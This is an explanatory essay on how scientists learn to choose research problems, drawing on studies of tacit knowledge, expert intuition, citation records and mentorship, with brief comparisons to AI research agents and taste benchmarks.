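# How Scientists Learn to Choose Research Problems, and What Self-Directed AI Agents Lack

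## What does choosing a research problem involve, and why is it hard to teach?

Choosing a research problem means deciding which question to work on before deciding how to answer it. Skill at this is called research taste, the ability to judge which questions and experiments are worth pursuing before anyone knows their outcomes. A bad choice can waste years, because careful work can't make up for choosing a question that nobody can yet answer or whose answer nobody needs. Few scientists take a course in choosing problems. In *How To Choose a Good Scientific Problem*, the biologist Uri Alon (2009) observed that his profession seldom discusses the subject openly and expects newcomers to work it out by watching their teachers. Engineers now face a similar difficulty with AI systems that can run experiments and, in some cases, set their own tasks.

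### Choosing a question and choosing an experiment

Formal education mostly trains people to solve problems that someone else has chosen. As ASEE Prism's *We’re Teaching Problem-Solving All Wrong* points out, a textbook exercise specifies the goal, and often which information matters and which concepts apply. A student can get very good at such exercises without ever having to decide whether a question is worth answering.

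*TastyBench*, an early attempt to measure research taste in language models, separates strategic taste (choosing a problem) from tactical taste (deciding how to work on it). Strategic taste also includes sensing that an odd result deserves a closer look. Tactical taste includes designing experiments that tell rival hypotheses apart and interpreting ambiguous results. Laser physics in the late 1960s, which the sociologist Harry Collins (1974) traced in *The TEA Set*, offers examples of both kinds of choice. Many laboratories wanted more power from gas lasers and tried to get it by running them at higher pressure. The decision to work on high pressure was strategic. One team made tactical choices when it replaced a row of metal pins in its electrode with fins and then strung trigger wires near them.

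The tactical choice is much easier to check. Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026), in *AI Research Preference Models*, study an AI system that can propose far more candidate solutions to a task than it can run. They had a language model predict which candidates were most promising, and the system's average score on a set of machine learning research tasks rose from 0.684 to 0.711, or to 0.729 when the model could also run small pilot experiments. This improvement could be measured because a benchmark had already set the tasks and the scoring method. Nobody has a comparable score for whether the tasks were worth setting, and *TastyBench* lists as an open question how strongly tactical taste correlates with strategic taste.

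### Alon's diagram

For the strategic choice, Alon drew a diagram with two axes, on which each candidate project is a point. The horizontal axis is feasibility, which he measures roughly by the expected time to finish and which depends on the researchers' skills and their laboratory's technology. The vertical axis is interest, meaning the expected gain in verifiable knowledge. If project A beats project B on both axes, the researcher crosses out B. The remaining projects form what engineers and economists call the Pareto front, where moving from one project to another gains interest only by giving up feasibility, or the other way round. Alon thought that a good deal of current science would not survive this comparison. He complained in particular about projects that are both difficult and dull, which he blamed partly on a belief that hard equals good.

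The choice among the surviving projects depends on how much weight a researcher gives each axis, and according to Alon the right weights change over a career. A beginning graduate student needs an easy problem, even a modest one, because quick results build confidence. The second project of a doctorate can give more weight to interest. Postdocs have little time, so they need a problem that is both feasible and interesting. New group leaders must pick a field for ten years or more and train students in it, so they may look for a grand challenge that can be divided into many smaller projects. Alon does not cover established researchers, but *How to develop a research question, Part II* (2014), a blog post that restates the diagram, suggests hard problems with a large gain in knowledge as good long-term goals for them.

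Collins recorded enough about the high-pressure laser to place it on this diagram, though neither he nor Alon does so. At the start the project belonged near the top left, interesting and apparently very hard. Nobody had run a gas laser above about half an atmosphere, and the team at a Canadian defence laboratory, which Collins calls Origin, had been told both in writing and in speech that its principle could not work. The team had a laser running at atmospheric pressure early in 1968, but military classification kept it secret for two years. By 1971 the same device had moved a long way to the right. Anyone who had built the simpler version before could build another in a few days, and the equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, but a plain copy added little to knowledge. One British laboratory still lost perhaps six months and £2,000 over the shaping of the electrodes, even though the project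 looked like a sensible first one for a student.

Interest turned out to be just as hard to judge. A journal rejected Origin's first article, submitted in late 1969, because the referee found it not particularly interesting. Within a few years, many laboratories had built their own versions, and two or three firms were selling them.

So the diagram lays out estimates that somebody has to supply. Alon warns that problems which look easy on paper are often hard in reality, and he calls the interest of a problem subjective. He advises scientists to separate their own curiosity from the louder opinions they hear from colleagues and at conferences, for instance by asking what they would work on if they were the only person on earth. He also advises taking time over the choice, and newcomers to his laboratory may not commit to a problem in their first three months. This advice comes from one scientist's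 experience, and he offers no test of whether people who follow it choose better.

Michael Fischbach, a bioengineer at Stanford, thinks people can learn the judgment as well as the diagram, and he teaches a course on it. According to Stanford News' *How to pick* (2024), he encourages students to brainstorm for months, gives them written prompts, and warns them of traps such as choosing a problem because it is easy or joining a trend too late. The article's only support for the course is Fischbach's own report that students value the slower pace. It does not compare the projects they later chose with anyone else's.

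### Tacit knowledge

The usual explanation of why such judgment is hard to teach comes from Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist turned philosopher. *Michael Polanyi and tacit knowledge* gives his starting point, from *The Tacit Dimension* (1967), as "we can know more than we can tell". Tacit knowledge is know-how that people use but do not, or cannot, fully write down.

Polanyi applied the idea to problem choice in a passage that *more Meno* reproduces. He began with a puzzle from Plato's dialogue *Meno*. Someone who knows what they are looking for has no problem to solve, and someone who doesn't know cannot expect to find anything. Yet scientists do look for things and find them. Polanyi concluded that they must have some knowledge of the hidden answer that they cannot state, and that seeing a good problem means correctly sensing that hidden answer.

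Bradie (1974) objected to this argument in *Polanyi on the Meno Paradox*, saying that the puzzle can be avoided without appealing to tacit knowing. Indeed, a searcher can know what conditions an answer must meet without knowing the answer. The laser builders knew that they wanted an even discharge at high pressure, but did not know what arrangement of electrodes would produce it. This explains how a search can start, but not how some people sense in advance which searches will be fruitful. Polanyi's remarks about apprenticeship are more useful there than his argument about the paradox. In a passage quoted in Veritas Journal's *Polanyi on Tradition and Authority*, he held that an apprentice who watches and copies a master picks up the rules of the art, including rules that the master does not know explicitly.

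Collins's study of the laser is the best-known evidence that such rules exist. In the summer of 1971 he located seven British laboratories that had built or were building a TEA (transversely excited atmospheric) laser. He interviewed their members, toured the apparatus, and later did the same at the North American laboratories where the technique originated. The topic suited him because it was easy to tell whether a laser worked. Nobody he spoke to had built one from written sources alone, including internal reports, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had learned through visits and telephone calls to a place with a working laser, or through an exchange of staff. Twice, people told him of failed attempts to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built one.

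The experts often did not know what their own success depended on. One laboratory passed on a set of equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the machining had to be very exact. Another group then succeeded completely with electrodes filed roughly to shape from templates, as did an American group with lengths of aluminium banister rail.

Secrecy also explains some of the result. Scientists admitted to Collins that they answered visitors' questions without volunteering anything, and a member of Origin said that a published article always gives enough detail to prove the work was done but never enough to repeat it. Collins warned that he had picked a new, experimental and untypical field, which probably suited his thesis unusually well.

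Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, later pulled these causes apart. He sorted what scientists pass on by personal contact into five kinds:

- concealed knowledge, which people hold back or which journals have no room for;
- mismatched salience, where expert and learner attend to different variables, so that one does not think to mention what the other does not think to ask;
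- ostensive knowledge, which a person has to point at, demonstrate or feel;
- unrecognized knowledge, meaning habits whose importance the expert has never noticed;
- uncognized knowledge, like the ability to speak one's native language correctly without knowing how.

Only the concealed kind would disappear if everyone wrote openly and at any length they liked.

The case in the 2001 article is closer to problem choice than the laser case is. For about twenty years, a group in Moscow had reported that sapphire crystals, once set ringing, lose their energy extremely slowly. Western laboratories could not reproduce the figures, and some of their members doubted them. In 1998 a team from Glasgow spent a week in Moscow and then hosted a Russian colleague for a week. Neither visit produced a measurement that matched the Moscow figures. But the Glasgow physicists had seen how carefully the Russians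 worked and were by then convinced that the result was real, so they kept trying through months of failure until they reproduced it in June 1999. They had first picked up the belief that the problem could be solved and was worth continuing to work on. Collins argues that, other things being equal, scientists persist longer with a result the surer they are that it is genuine.

### Why choices leave even less of a record

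Both of Collins's cases concern people repeating something that others had already done. Choosing a new problem probably depends on unwritten knowledge at least as much, and less of the process is recorded. Articles describe laboratory techniques in a methods section, however incompletely, but they have no customary place for the other projects the researchers considered or the ones they abandoned. *a model of research skill*, an informal post on how people learn to do research, points out that published papers come, in theory at least, from the ideas that worked, so a reader who hopes to learn taste from them may never see the failures. This argument is based on how publishing works, not on a count of abandoned projects. *TastyBench* had the same limitation. Its test used only published papers, so it could not show whether a model can tell when an idea will fail.

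Even the scientist who chooses a project learns only whether that one succeeds, because nobody runs the alternatives. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) could avoid this problem for AI systems because the experiments were small. The systems proposed and ranked 415 experiments, and a separate program then attempted all of them, including the lowest-ranked. A human laboratory can't attempt every doctoral project it considers.

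In Collins's terms, a list of abandoned projects is concealed knowledge, which scientists could write down if they had a reason to and somewhere to publish it. The hunch that made someone abandon a project in its second month may be a deeper kind of tacit knowledge, which better records would do less to convey.

### How choices get corrected

If reading teaches so little about problem choice, scientists have to learn it largely from what happens to the choices they make. Here, a correction mechanism is anything that shows a researcher that a choice of problem was bad and changes the next choice. What a researcher can learn from it depends on who gives the correction, how soon it comes, what it assesses, and how much the researcher loses by choosing badly. It may assess validity (whether the result is right), feasibility (whether anyone could have done the work with the means available), or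 importance (whether the answer was worth having).

The story of the laser shows that these properties don't always occur together. When a design was bad, an electric arc broke through the gas. That correction came immediately from the apparatus and required some machining, but it didn't show whether a high-pressure laser was worth building. The referee who rejected Origin's article did judge importance, but nearly two years after the laser first ran, and other laboratories' later enthusiasm suggests that the referee was wrong. Even a slow, expensive and mistaken correction can change what a scientist does next.

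Human researchers get four main corrections of this sort. Mentoring comes from a more experienced scientist, often before the work begins, and can address all three kinds of judgment. Being stopped early means a supervisor, lab group or funder ends a project before it has taken much time; Collins mentions a university whose grant application failed because it resembled another university's project. Community reception is how referees and readers judge finished work. Career consequences are the slowest, since jobs and grants depend on years of choices taken together, and a young scientist may not get a second chance.

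AI systems have begun to receive a different kind of correction. A research agent is an AI system that plans, runs and reports experiments over many steps. Kanke notes that such agents can now carry out much of an empirical study, from the literature search to the written report. But he also cites a 2026 risk assessment by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, which found no evidence that any of four leading AI developers relied on agents to set research agendas. In a self-generated curriculum, an AI system proposes its own sequence of training tasks, typically with one role setting the tasks and another attempting them. The system gets its feedback from a program's score, its own success rate or another model's rating, whereas a doctoral student would get it from a supervisor or a referee.

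## Do scientists get better at choosing problems with experience?

Laboratories usually let their senior members choose problems, presumably because they expect years of research to have improved those members' judgment. It may have, but senior scientists could also have been better or luckier than their peers from the start, and have stayed in science partly for that reason. There is only indirect evidence about which explanation is correct. There are fairly good reasons to expect experience to improve a scientist's sense of what is feasible, but much weaker reasons to expect it to teach which questions will turn out to matter.

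### When experience produces good judgment

*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) explains when an expert's intuition deserves trust. Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career on experiments in which intuition went wrong, while Gary Klein studied experts whose intuition worked, such as commanders of fire crews. The two psychologists report that they expected to disagree but mostly did not. Both accept Herbert Simon's definition of intuition as simply recognition, in which a cue in the situation brings back something in memory that supplies the answer. For example, nurses in neonatal intensive care could spot babies with a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses could not explain how, but interviewers later drew out the cues, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical literature.

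On this account, people develop skilled hunches only in a regular environment, where cues have a stable relationship to what happens next, and only with prolonged practice and fast, clear feedback. A regular environment can still be uncertain. In poker the best play often loses, but good players improve because it wins more often than the alternatives. In long-term political forecasting, by contrast, experts in a fifteen-year study by Philip Tetlock did no better than untrained newspaper readers, and Kahneman and Klein conclude that the task is impossible. They add that confidence is a poor guide to skill, because people who succeed by chance can easily come to believe they are skilled.

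Kahneman and Klein don't apply these conditions to the choice of research problems. They cite a review by James Shanteau that places physicists, astronomers and mathematicians among the professions with genuine expertise, but they also think that most expertise is "fractionated", meaning that a person is skilled at some tasks and unskilled at others that look similar. Auditors, for example, may be good with accounts receivable and much less good at spotting signs of fraud. Likewise, a physicist who is excellent at solving problems could be ordinary at choosing them. Research experience doesn't guarantee sound intuition about methods either. When Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked experienced methodologists, two of whom had written statistics textbooks, to choose sample sizes by intuition, the methodologists chose badly and ignored rules they certainly knew.

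The environment in which scientists choose problems is probably regular enough for them to learn to judge feasibility, at least within one field. Whether a laboratory has built similar equipment, or whether its instruments can make a needed measurement, should help predict the feasibility of the next project as well as the last one. But these cues can go out of date, as they did within about three years for the high-pressure laser.

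Importance is harder to judge because it depends on what other scientists discover and want years later. Judging it therefore seems closer to political forecasting than to firefighting. A topic that has produced several fine results may have few left to give, so its record is an ambiguous guide to its future. Research fields also keep changing, and Shanteau found that experts do better when the thing they judge is stable.

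The feedback is also slow and easy to misread. A project that fails after three years may have been a bad choice, a good choice badly carried out, or a good choice that ran into bad luck. Feedback can also confirm a mistaken belief. Kahneman and Klein take an example from Robin Hogarth, who calls such environments "wicked". An early twentieth-century physician believed he could sense which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands in between, so he infected them and his predictions came true. In a milder case, a famous scientist's choice of topic could attract students and money that make the topic flourish, and the scientist could then take this as proof of having chosen well.

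### Ten outcomes in thirty years

That leaves practice. Suppose a scientist works on one project at a time and each takes three years, so a thirty-year career produces ten outcomes. Suppose also that ordinary judgment picks a successful project 30% of the time and good judgment 50% of the time, a large and valuable difference. How many projects would it take to tell from the record that a scientist with good judgment is doing better than 30%?

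The usual one-sample test, with a 5% two-sided threshold for false alarms and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, gives

n = [(1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7) + 0.84 × √(0.5 × 0.5)) / (0.5 − 0.3)]² ≈ 44 projects,

where 1.96 and 0.84 are the values of the normal distribution that go with those two requirements. At three years each, 44 projects take 132 years.

Ten projects are far too few. A scientist with a true success rate of 50% would need at least seven successes out of ten to pass the test, which would happen only about 17% of the time. A scientist with a true rate of 30% would have five or more successes about 15% of the time, and could gain an undeserved reputation for taste.

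A scientist can learn something without a significance test. Five successes in ten projects are about 2.4 times as likely at a 50% success rate as at a 30% rate, so they are some evidence of good judgment. But this evidence only concerns how well the scientist chooses overall. To choose better, a scientist has to learn which kinds of problem succeed more often. Comparing two kinds, with the same success rates and thresholds, would take about 93 projects of each.

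The assumptions are also too pessimistic for some people. Projects rarely succeed or fail outright, and an early pilot can reveal a good deal before the three years are up. A group leader who runs ten projects at once would see 44 outcomes in a little over thirteen years, although these would be harder to interpret because different people would carry out the projects. For a student or postdoc, the calculation is realistic or even optimistic, since a doctorate may include only one or two serious choices of problem.

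Scientists who learn to choose problems well almost certainly learn partly from other people's projects. Forty colleagues who talk honestly about what they tried and why it failed would describe more outcomes than a scientist sees in one career. Published papers mostly leave out the failures, so much of this experience has to come from conversation.

### What citation records show

If scientists got steadily better at choosing problems, their later papers should have more impact. Sinatra, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact*, looked for this pattern in the careers of 2,887 physicists who had published in the *Physical Review* journals for at least twenty years. They measured a paper's impact by its citation count ten years after publication.

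Sinatra and colleagues' main finding is that a physicist's most-cited paper is equally likely to fall anywhere in the sequence of his or her papers. Frank Wilczek won a Nobel Prize for his first paper, while John Fenn published his Nobel-winning work late in life, after Yale had forced him to retire. For the most successful physicists, average impact rises over a career, but the same rise appeared when Sinatra and colleagues randomly shuffled the citation counts among each physicist's own papers. These physicists publish more papers per year as their careers go on, which gives them more chances of producing a very highly cited paper.

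This doesn't mean that everyone is equally good. Sinatra and colleagues first tried a model in which all papers by all physicists draw their impact from one common distribution, so that only the number of papers distinguishes one person from another. It failed. In particular, physicists whose other papers had more citations also had more highly cited best papers, in a way that the model could not reproduce. They replaced it with a model in which the impact of a paper is

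c = Q × p.

In this model, each scientist has a Q that stays the same for their whole career, while p is the potential of a particular project, which the scientist draws at random from a distribution shared by everyone. Q is estimated from the average logarithm of a scientist's citation counts, so one famous paper changes it only a little. Three physicists with about 100 papers each had Q values of 9.99, 3.31 and 1.49. A physicist with a Q of about 1.2 needs at least 100 papers for the best one to reach 30 citations on average, while a physicist with the same output and a Q of 10 can expect a paper with 250.

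Most of the variation is still between papers by the same scientist. Roughly a fifth is between scientists, based on fitted variances of 0.21 for the logarithm of Q and 0.93 for the logarithm of p.

Q also hardly changes over a career. Sinatra and colleagues estimated it separately for the first and second halves of the publication records of 823 physicists, each with at least 50 papers. For 95.1% of them, the difference was no larger than chance would produce. Taken at face value, this is evidence that scientists don't keep getting better at choosing problems, at least not enough to affect their citations.

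The most important reason not to take this finding quite at face value is that the model can't separate choosing a problem well from working on it well. Sinatra and colleagues conclude that everyone draws projects from the same distribution, and they describe Q as what a scientist makes of a project after drawing it. But they calculate a project's potential by dividing the paper's citations by the author's Q. A physicist who always picked better problems than other people would therefore have a high Q and ordinary luck, just like a physicist who did ordinary problems unusually well. What is counted as luck also includes everything that makes one of a scientist's papers differ from the next, including good and bad choices of problem.

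Impact also depends on choice, execution and how other people receive the work. Someone could choose better at fifty than at thirty but spend less time in the laboratory, and the two changes could cancel out. The test is also too noisy to reveal much about individuals. For a physicist with exactly 50 papers, the fitted variance implies that Q could by chance come out 70% higher in the second half than in the first. An average improvement across hundreds of physicists should be easier to see, but Sinatra and colleagues report no systematic change.

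The sample also excludes young scientists who left early, as Sinatra and colleagues acknowledge, because all 2,887 physicists had careers of at least twenty years. If people learn most of what they will ever learn about choosing problems during their doctorate, or if the worst choosers leave soon after it, the records of those who stayed would look flat.

Other researchers dispute what Q measures. *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (2021) offers an explanation that doesn't involve talent, in which scientists cite a few papers at random and copy some of their references. It suggests that an upgraded version of this process could also explain why some scientists have many high-impact papers. *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (2017) notes that the Q model is designed mainly to capture differences between people and reveals little about how impact changes within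 a career. *Success and luck in creative careers* (2019) fits the same model to creative careers and gets results consistent with those for scientists, so Q may have little to do with research problems in particular. Sinatra and colleagues say they do not know where differences in Q come from, and they list education, institution, gender and the size of the research community among the possible influences.

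### What experts decide when they take on a problem

Interviews give more direct evidence of how scientists choose problems. In *A Detailed Characterization of the Expert Problem-Solving Process in Science and Engineering*, Price, Kim and colleagues (2021) asked experts in science, medicine and engineering to describe in detail how they had solved one problem from their work. They used the interviews to identify 29 decisions that recur across fields, from setting goals to judging whether a conclusion follows from the data.

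Three of the decisions are close to the two axes of Alon's diagram. Price and colleagues found that, of 31 interviews, 61% included a decision about what is important in the field, 77% one about whether the problem fits the solver's expertise, and 74% one about whether the problem is solvable. The average interview contained 85% of the 29 decisions, according to Wieman and Price's OECD chapter on the same research. So experts report weighing importance and feasibility, but somewhat less often than they report the average decision on the list. Perhaps someone else had already decided that the problem was important, or perhaps the experts decided this without noticing.

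The order of events also varied a lot. Some experts began with importance and goals, while others began with an odd observation or a feature of their system that made them curious. One ecologist heard about a study of fish migration, became interested, and decided to analyse published work on whether migration was changing across animal species. She still had to ask whether enough analyses existed for the project and whether her group was equipped to do it.

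Experience could plausibly improve judgments of feasibility by giving scientists better models of the systems they study. Wieman and Price found that all the experts relied on simplified models of how their system works to think through possible actions and predict the results. Klein's fire commanders did much the same when they imagined carrying out a plan before ordering it. A scientist with a better model can foresee more of the ways in which a project might fail. It is less clear how a model of ocean currents or electrons would help anyone predict what other scientists will find interesting.

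Wieman and Price also say that most of the 29 decisions apply at nearly every level of education, but that deciding what is important in the field and deciding whether a problem fits one's expertise matter only at high levels. If so, scientists start practising these two late, when each attempt takes years.

The interviews can't show that experts make any of these decisions well. The interviewers recorded that an expert made a choice, but not how. They also asked only about problems the experts had solved, so the list includes no cases where someone wrongly judged a problem solvable.

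### Problem finding among art students

The study people most often cite as evidence that finding problems is a separate skill took place in an art school. Sawyer's *The 1960s Art School Experiment That Redefined Creativity* describes how the psychologists Jacob Getzels and Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi had 31 students visit a studio one at a time in 1964. The studio held 27 objects, including a bunch of grapes, a steel gearshift and a glass prism. Each student chose some of them, arranged them on a table and had an hour to draw them.

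About half the students settled quickly on an arrangement and spent the rest of the hour drawing it. The others kept handling objects, changing the arrangement and starting again, some for as long as 50 minutes. Art critics judged the drawings by this second group, the problem finders, more original and more attractive. Five years after the students graduated, the researchers traced 27 of them and recorded details such as gallery shows and sales. The problem finders had been far more successful, and 8 of the 11 students who had done the least problem finding had given up art.

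The result is striking given that the observation took only one hour, but the study was small and accounts of it differ. Sawyer, a former doctoral student of Csikszentmihalyi, reports 27 students at the follow-up, while HKU's *Problem finding in art* says the researchers traced all 31. edCircuit puts the first follow-up seven years after the experiment and describes a second one eleven years later, when the problem finders were again the most successful. HKU also mentions a 1985 replication by Moore in which middle-school students wrote stories or other texts instead of drawing.

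Even if every detail is right, the finding is about differences between people. The researchers watched each student choose only once, so they could not see whether anyone got better at finding problems. Students who explored for longer may also have cared more about art, which would help explain why fewer of them left it. And an artist can easily start a drawing again, while a scientist who changes the problem after two years has lost that time. The study gives some indirect support to Alon and Fischbach's advice to take time before committing to a problem, but testing the advice would require telling half the students to explore for longer and seeing whether their drawings improved.

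### Measuring growth directly

None of these studies measures whether scientists get better at choosing problems. Studies of doctoral students' research skills, such as those by David Feldon and colleagues, come closer because they track people over time, but they measure skill at designing and writing up a study rather than deciding which study to do.

A direct test would ask the same scientists, every few years, to rank candidate problems before anyone knew the answers. Other people would then have to work on both the high-ranked and the low-ranked problems, as in Kanke's test of AI systems, and do equally good work on each. An easier test would ask first-year students and professors to rank old grant proposals with the names removed, and compare their rankings with what the projects later produced. Professors might remember how some of the projects turned out, so the proposals would have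 to come from outside their specialty, where their experience may help them least.

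## What do students learn from mentors, and from whom in the lab?

Most scientists see too few outcomes of their own to work out which problems lead to good results, so they have good reason to rely on an older scientist's judgment. *Scientific Elite* (1977), by the sociologist Harriet Zuckerman, is the classic study of masters and apprentices among top scientists. It draws on biographies, publication lists and detailed interviews with 41 of the 56 Nobel laureates then living in the United States. *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields* (Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi, 2020) credits Zuckerman with the phrase "tacit information" for the knowledge that apprentices pick up from such masters, and cites her book for the claim that this includes how to select problems and frame research questions. It also quotes a National Science Foundation report in which "breakthrough scientists" named close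 contact with a great teacher as a dominant factor in their success.

Nobel laureates are not well placed to say where their judgment came from. They look back from a success, and nobody interviewed the apprentices who learned from the same masters and won nothing. Zuckerman also offers a rival explanation. She found that future laureates gained one advantage after another over their careers, which widened the gap between them and other scientists in both performance and rewards. A famous master may have taught them to choose good problems, or may only have given them a better start.

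### Mentors who had not yet won their prizes

Ma and colleagues used career records to look for the effect of mentoring. They linked doctoral theses and two academic family trees to publication databases, which gave them 37,157 mentors and protégés in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics. These scientists published 1,167,518 papers between 1960 and 2017.

Strong students seek out famous mentors, so comparing the students of famous and obscure mentors would reveal little about what the mentors taught. Ma and colleagues instead matched mentors who would later win a scientific prize with mentors who looked the same at the time on 11 attributes: discipline, gender, year of first publication, number of papers, citations, h-index (the largest number h for which a scientist has h papers with at least h citations each), the standing of the journals they published in, number of students,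 number of coauthors, topic, and rank of university. The future prizewinners' students all graduated before the prize, when neither they nor a hiring committee could know that it was coming.

These protégés were 5.2 times as likely as the others to win a prize themselves, and 4.4 times as likely to enter the US National Academy of Sciences. The two figures fell to 2.1 and 1.4 in a regression that compared people within the matched groups and adjusted for many other differences. The Academy figure is shaky because its standard error gives a 95% interval from about 1.03 to 2.0, while the interval for prizes runs from about 1.5 to 2.9.

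The regression behind the lower figures holds constant, among other things, the protégés' own citations, their number of coauthors, and whether any coauthor had won a prize. A good mentor might improve all of these, so holding them constant removes part of what mentoring may have done, along with some differences unrelated to it. The lower figures are therefore not simply corrected versions of the higher ones.

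For about ten years after graduation, the protégés of future prizewinners had weaker records than the others, with an average of 28 citations a year against 37. They also published less and had fewer coauthors. After that, their records became the stronger ones. Early leads in science normally grow, so Ma and colleagues think their comparison, if anything, understates the advantage. This pattern is also what one would expect if these protégés had learned to choose questions that take longer to answer and whose importance others are slow to recognise.

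But the reversal could also have occurred because the mentor became famous in the meantime. Ma and colleagues tried to rule this out by repeating the comparison for protégés who had graduated at least ten years before the mentor's prize, and the ratios hardly changed (5.7 for prizes and 4.3 for the Academy). Those protégés had time to build their own reputations first, but they could still win prizes after the mentor had won, when the mentor's recommendation would probably carry more weight.

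### Did the better students find the better mentors?

A more serious problem is that the matching covers mentors but not students, so it assumes that mentors with equal records attract equally good students. Ma and colleagues call the future prizewinner's extra ability "hidden". It is hidden from anyone who looks only at a publication database, but a student who has heard several professors talk about their work may be able to tell whose work is most promising. Such a student already has some research taste and might have done well with any of them. Mentors also choose their students, and a professor who is good at choosing problems could also be good at choosing students.

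Ma and colleagues found that the two groups of protégés got first jobs at universities of nearly identical rank, later advised similar numbers of students, and did not differ in IQ in a sample with Mensa scores. These checks make a large gap in general ability unlikely. But they don't measure how well the students chose problems, the trait that matters here, because nobody tests doctoral applicants on it. The university ranks were also divided into only three bands, with almost two thirds of each group in the middle one, which could easily have hidden a moderate difference in how promising the students looked.

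Random assignment of students to mentors would settle the question, but Ma and colleagues rule it out because it could harm careers. The closest thing to it happened in Germany, where the Nazi government stripped about 18% of mathematics professors of their posts between 1933 and 1934, including some of the most eminent, according to Times Higher Education. In *Quality Matters*, Waldinger (2010) used these expulsions to estimate how much faculty quality affects doctoral students. The government did not choose whom to expel based on how promising their students were, so a department that lost good professors did not necessarily lose good students too.

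A one-standard-deviation increase in faculty quality raised a student's chance of publishing the dissertation in a top journal by 13 percentage points, of becoming a full professor by 10 points, and of having any lifetime citations by 16 points. Students whose supervisors were highly cited suffered most from the expulsions.

This is much better evidence than matching provides that mentors cause some of their students' success, but it is less specific about how. Waldinger measured the combined effect of everything a student lost with a supervisor in 1933, which may also have included months of work, a half-finished topic and somebody to write letters of recommendation. Expensive equipment is an unlikely explanation, since mathematics in the 1930s needed little of it, but a dissertation can reach a top journal because the supervisor suggested the right question, spotted a mistake in the proof,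 or had a name the editor trusted.

### Postdocs and senior students

Doctoral students in laboratory sciences spend much of the week with people other than their supervisor. In what education researchers call cascading mentorship, the principal investigator, who heads the lab, mentors the postdocs, the postdocs mentor senior students, and the senior students mentor junior ones. Feldon, Litson and colleagues (2019), in *Postdocs’ Lab Engagement Predicts Trajectories of Ph.D. Students’ Skill Development*, examined whether this arrangement or a single devoted supervisor improves students' skills more.

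One study followed 336 students who began doctorates in the biological sciences at 53 American universities in the autumn of 2014. Every year for four years, each student submitted research writing that nobody else had edited, such as a draft article or a dissertation proposal. Two blind raters scored it on 12 skills covering every stage of a study, including context, use of the literature, testable hypotheses, controls, experimental design, data analysis, conclusions and acknowledgement of limitations. The students also reported the amount and quality of their contact with faculty, and who in their lab took part in various research activities.

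Students' skills were more likely to grow in labs where postdocs took an active part in discussions. Students in these labs had 4.20 times the odds of improving steadily over the four years, and 5.14 times the odds of moving up a skill group, or staying in the top one, between the third and fourth years. When senior students took part in discussions, the odds of that second outcome were 4.50 times as high. Merely having postdocs in the lab made no measurable difference. Neither what principal investigators did in the lab nor the amount or quality of contact with faculty predicted whether a student's skills would grow.

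Feldon and colleagues describe these students as four or five times "as likely" to improve, which overstates the result because the figures are ratios of odds. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 20% of students without active postdocs followed the rising path, their odds would be 1 to 4. Multiplying those odds by 4.20 gives 1.05 to 1, or a chance of about 51% for students with active postdocs. That would be about two and a half times as high as 20%, which is still a big difference.

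The estimates are also imprecise. The 95% intervals run from 1.59 to 11.10 for the first figure and from 1.69 to 15.60 for the second, so the true effect could be modest or very large. Only 7% of the 297 students analysed, about 21 people, made a positive move between the third and fourth years, and 57% of the writing scores were missing by the fourth year. Feldon and colleagues tested 78 variables against three outcomes. They corrected for the number of tests, but the few associations that remain significant after so many tests tend to look stronger than they are.

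Faculty may have an effect that the study failed to find. If almost every principal investigator takes part in lab discussions, a regression has little variation from which to estimate their effect, even if the discussions would be much worse without them. Faculty may also help most in ways the survey did not cover, such as stopping a bad project early. Labs where postdocs talk a lot probably differ from quieter labs in other ways, such as funding and the kind of student they attract.

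Four years of doctoral training did not reliably improve students' research writing. About half the students stayed level or declined slightly, roughly a third improved steadily, and the rest declined and then recovered. The accepted manuscript gives the number of steady improvers as 75 but their share as 35.4%. The 75 is probably a slip, since 105 would fit both that percentage and the total of 297, but the conclusion holds with either number.

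The 12 skills did not include choosing a problem. The closest were framing hypotheses and discussing the implications of the findings. The survey asked who in the lab took part in identifying a specific question to investigate, but none of the answers predicted growth in the skills that the raters scored. They might have predicted growth in judging problems, which the study did not measure.

Students' accounts suggest that most of what postdocs teach is technical. In *Biomedical Ph.D. Students Enrolled in Two Elite Universities in the United Kingdom and the United States*, 26 of 32 students said they got the technical knowledge for their experiments mainly from postdocs or more senior students. Feldon and colleagues interviewed 82 of their students, and nearly half described postdocs as valued mentors. The help they mentioned most often was hands-on instruction (18 students), followed by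 professional and academic feedback (17). Another 13 said that a postdoc showed them what an academic career might look like.

That last kind of help could matter for problem choice. A postdoc is usually about to choose the topic their next job depends on, and students can watch them do it. A professor made the same choice years ago and may remember only what worked. The same closeness helped Collins's laser builders. This suggests that students could learn to choose problems from postdocs, but no study has yet shown that they do.

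### Learning from two mentors

If judgment passes from person to person, a student with two mentors can compare two versions of it. Liénard, Achakulvisut and colleagues (2018), in *Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers*, studied 18,856 researchers, mostly neuroscientists, for whom an online academic family tree listed both a doctoral and a postdoctoral mentor. They compared the words in the abstracts of each trainee and both mentors, excluding papers the three had written with one another. They also checked whether each trainee went on to train at least one student or postdoc, which usually requires an independent position in the life sciences, and found that about 60% never did.

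Those who did had tended to write papers that resembled the work of both mentors, whose own work had less in common than usual. So the students with the best prospects were those who drew on mentors in two different fields. A student who trained in two unrelated labs but carried nothing from one to the other would not have had the same advantage.

The postdoctoral mentor mattered more than the doctoral one. For each additional person a postdoctoral mentor trained per decade, the trainee's odds of staying in academia rose by 8.9%. Liénard and colleagues considered whether successful trainees were simply moving to a busier lab after the doctorate, but the ratio between the two mentors' training rates was not predictive. Overall, facts about the mentors' careers, such as how many people they had trained, predicted a trainee's success better than similarity between anyone's papers did. That fits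 an explanation based on resources and contacts at least as well as one based on ideas.

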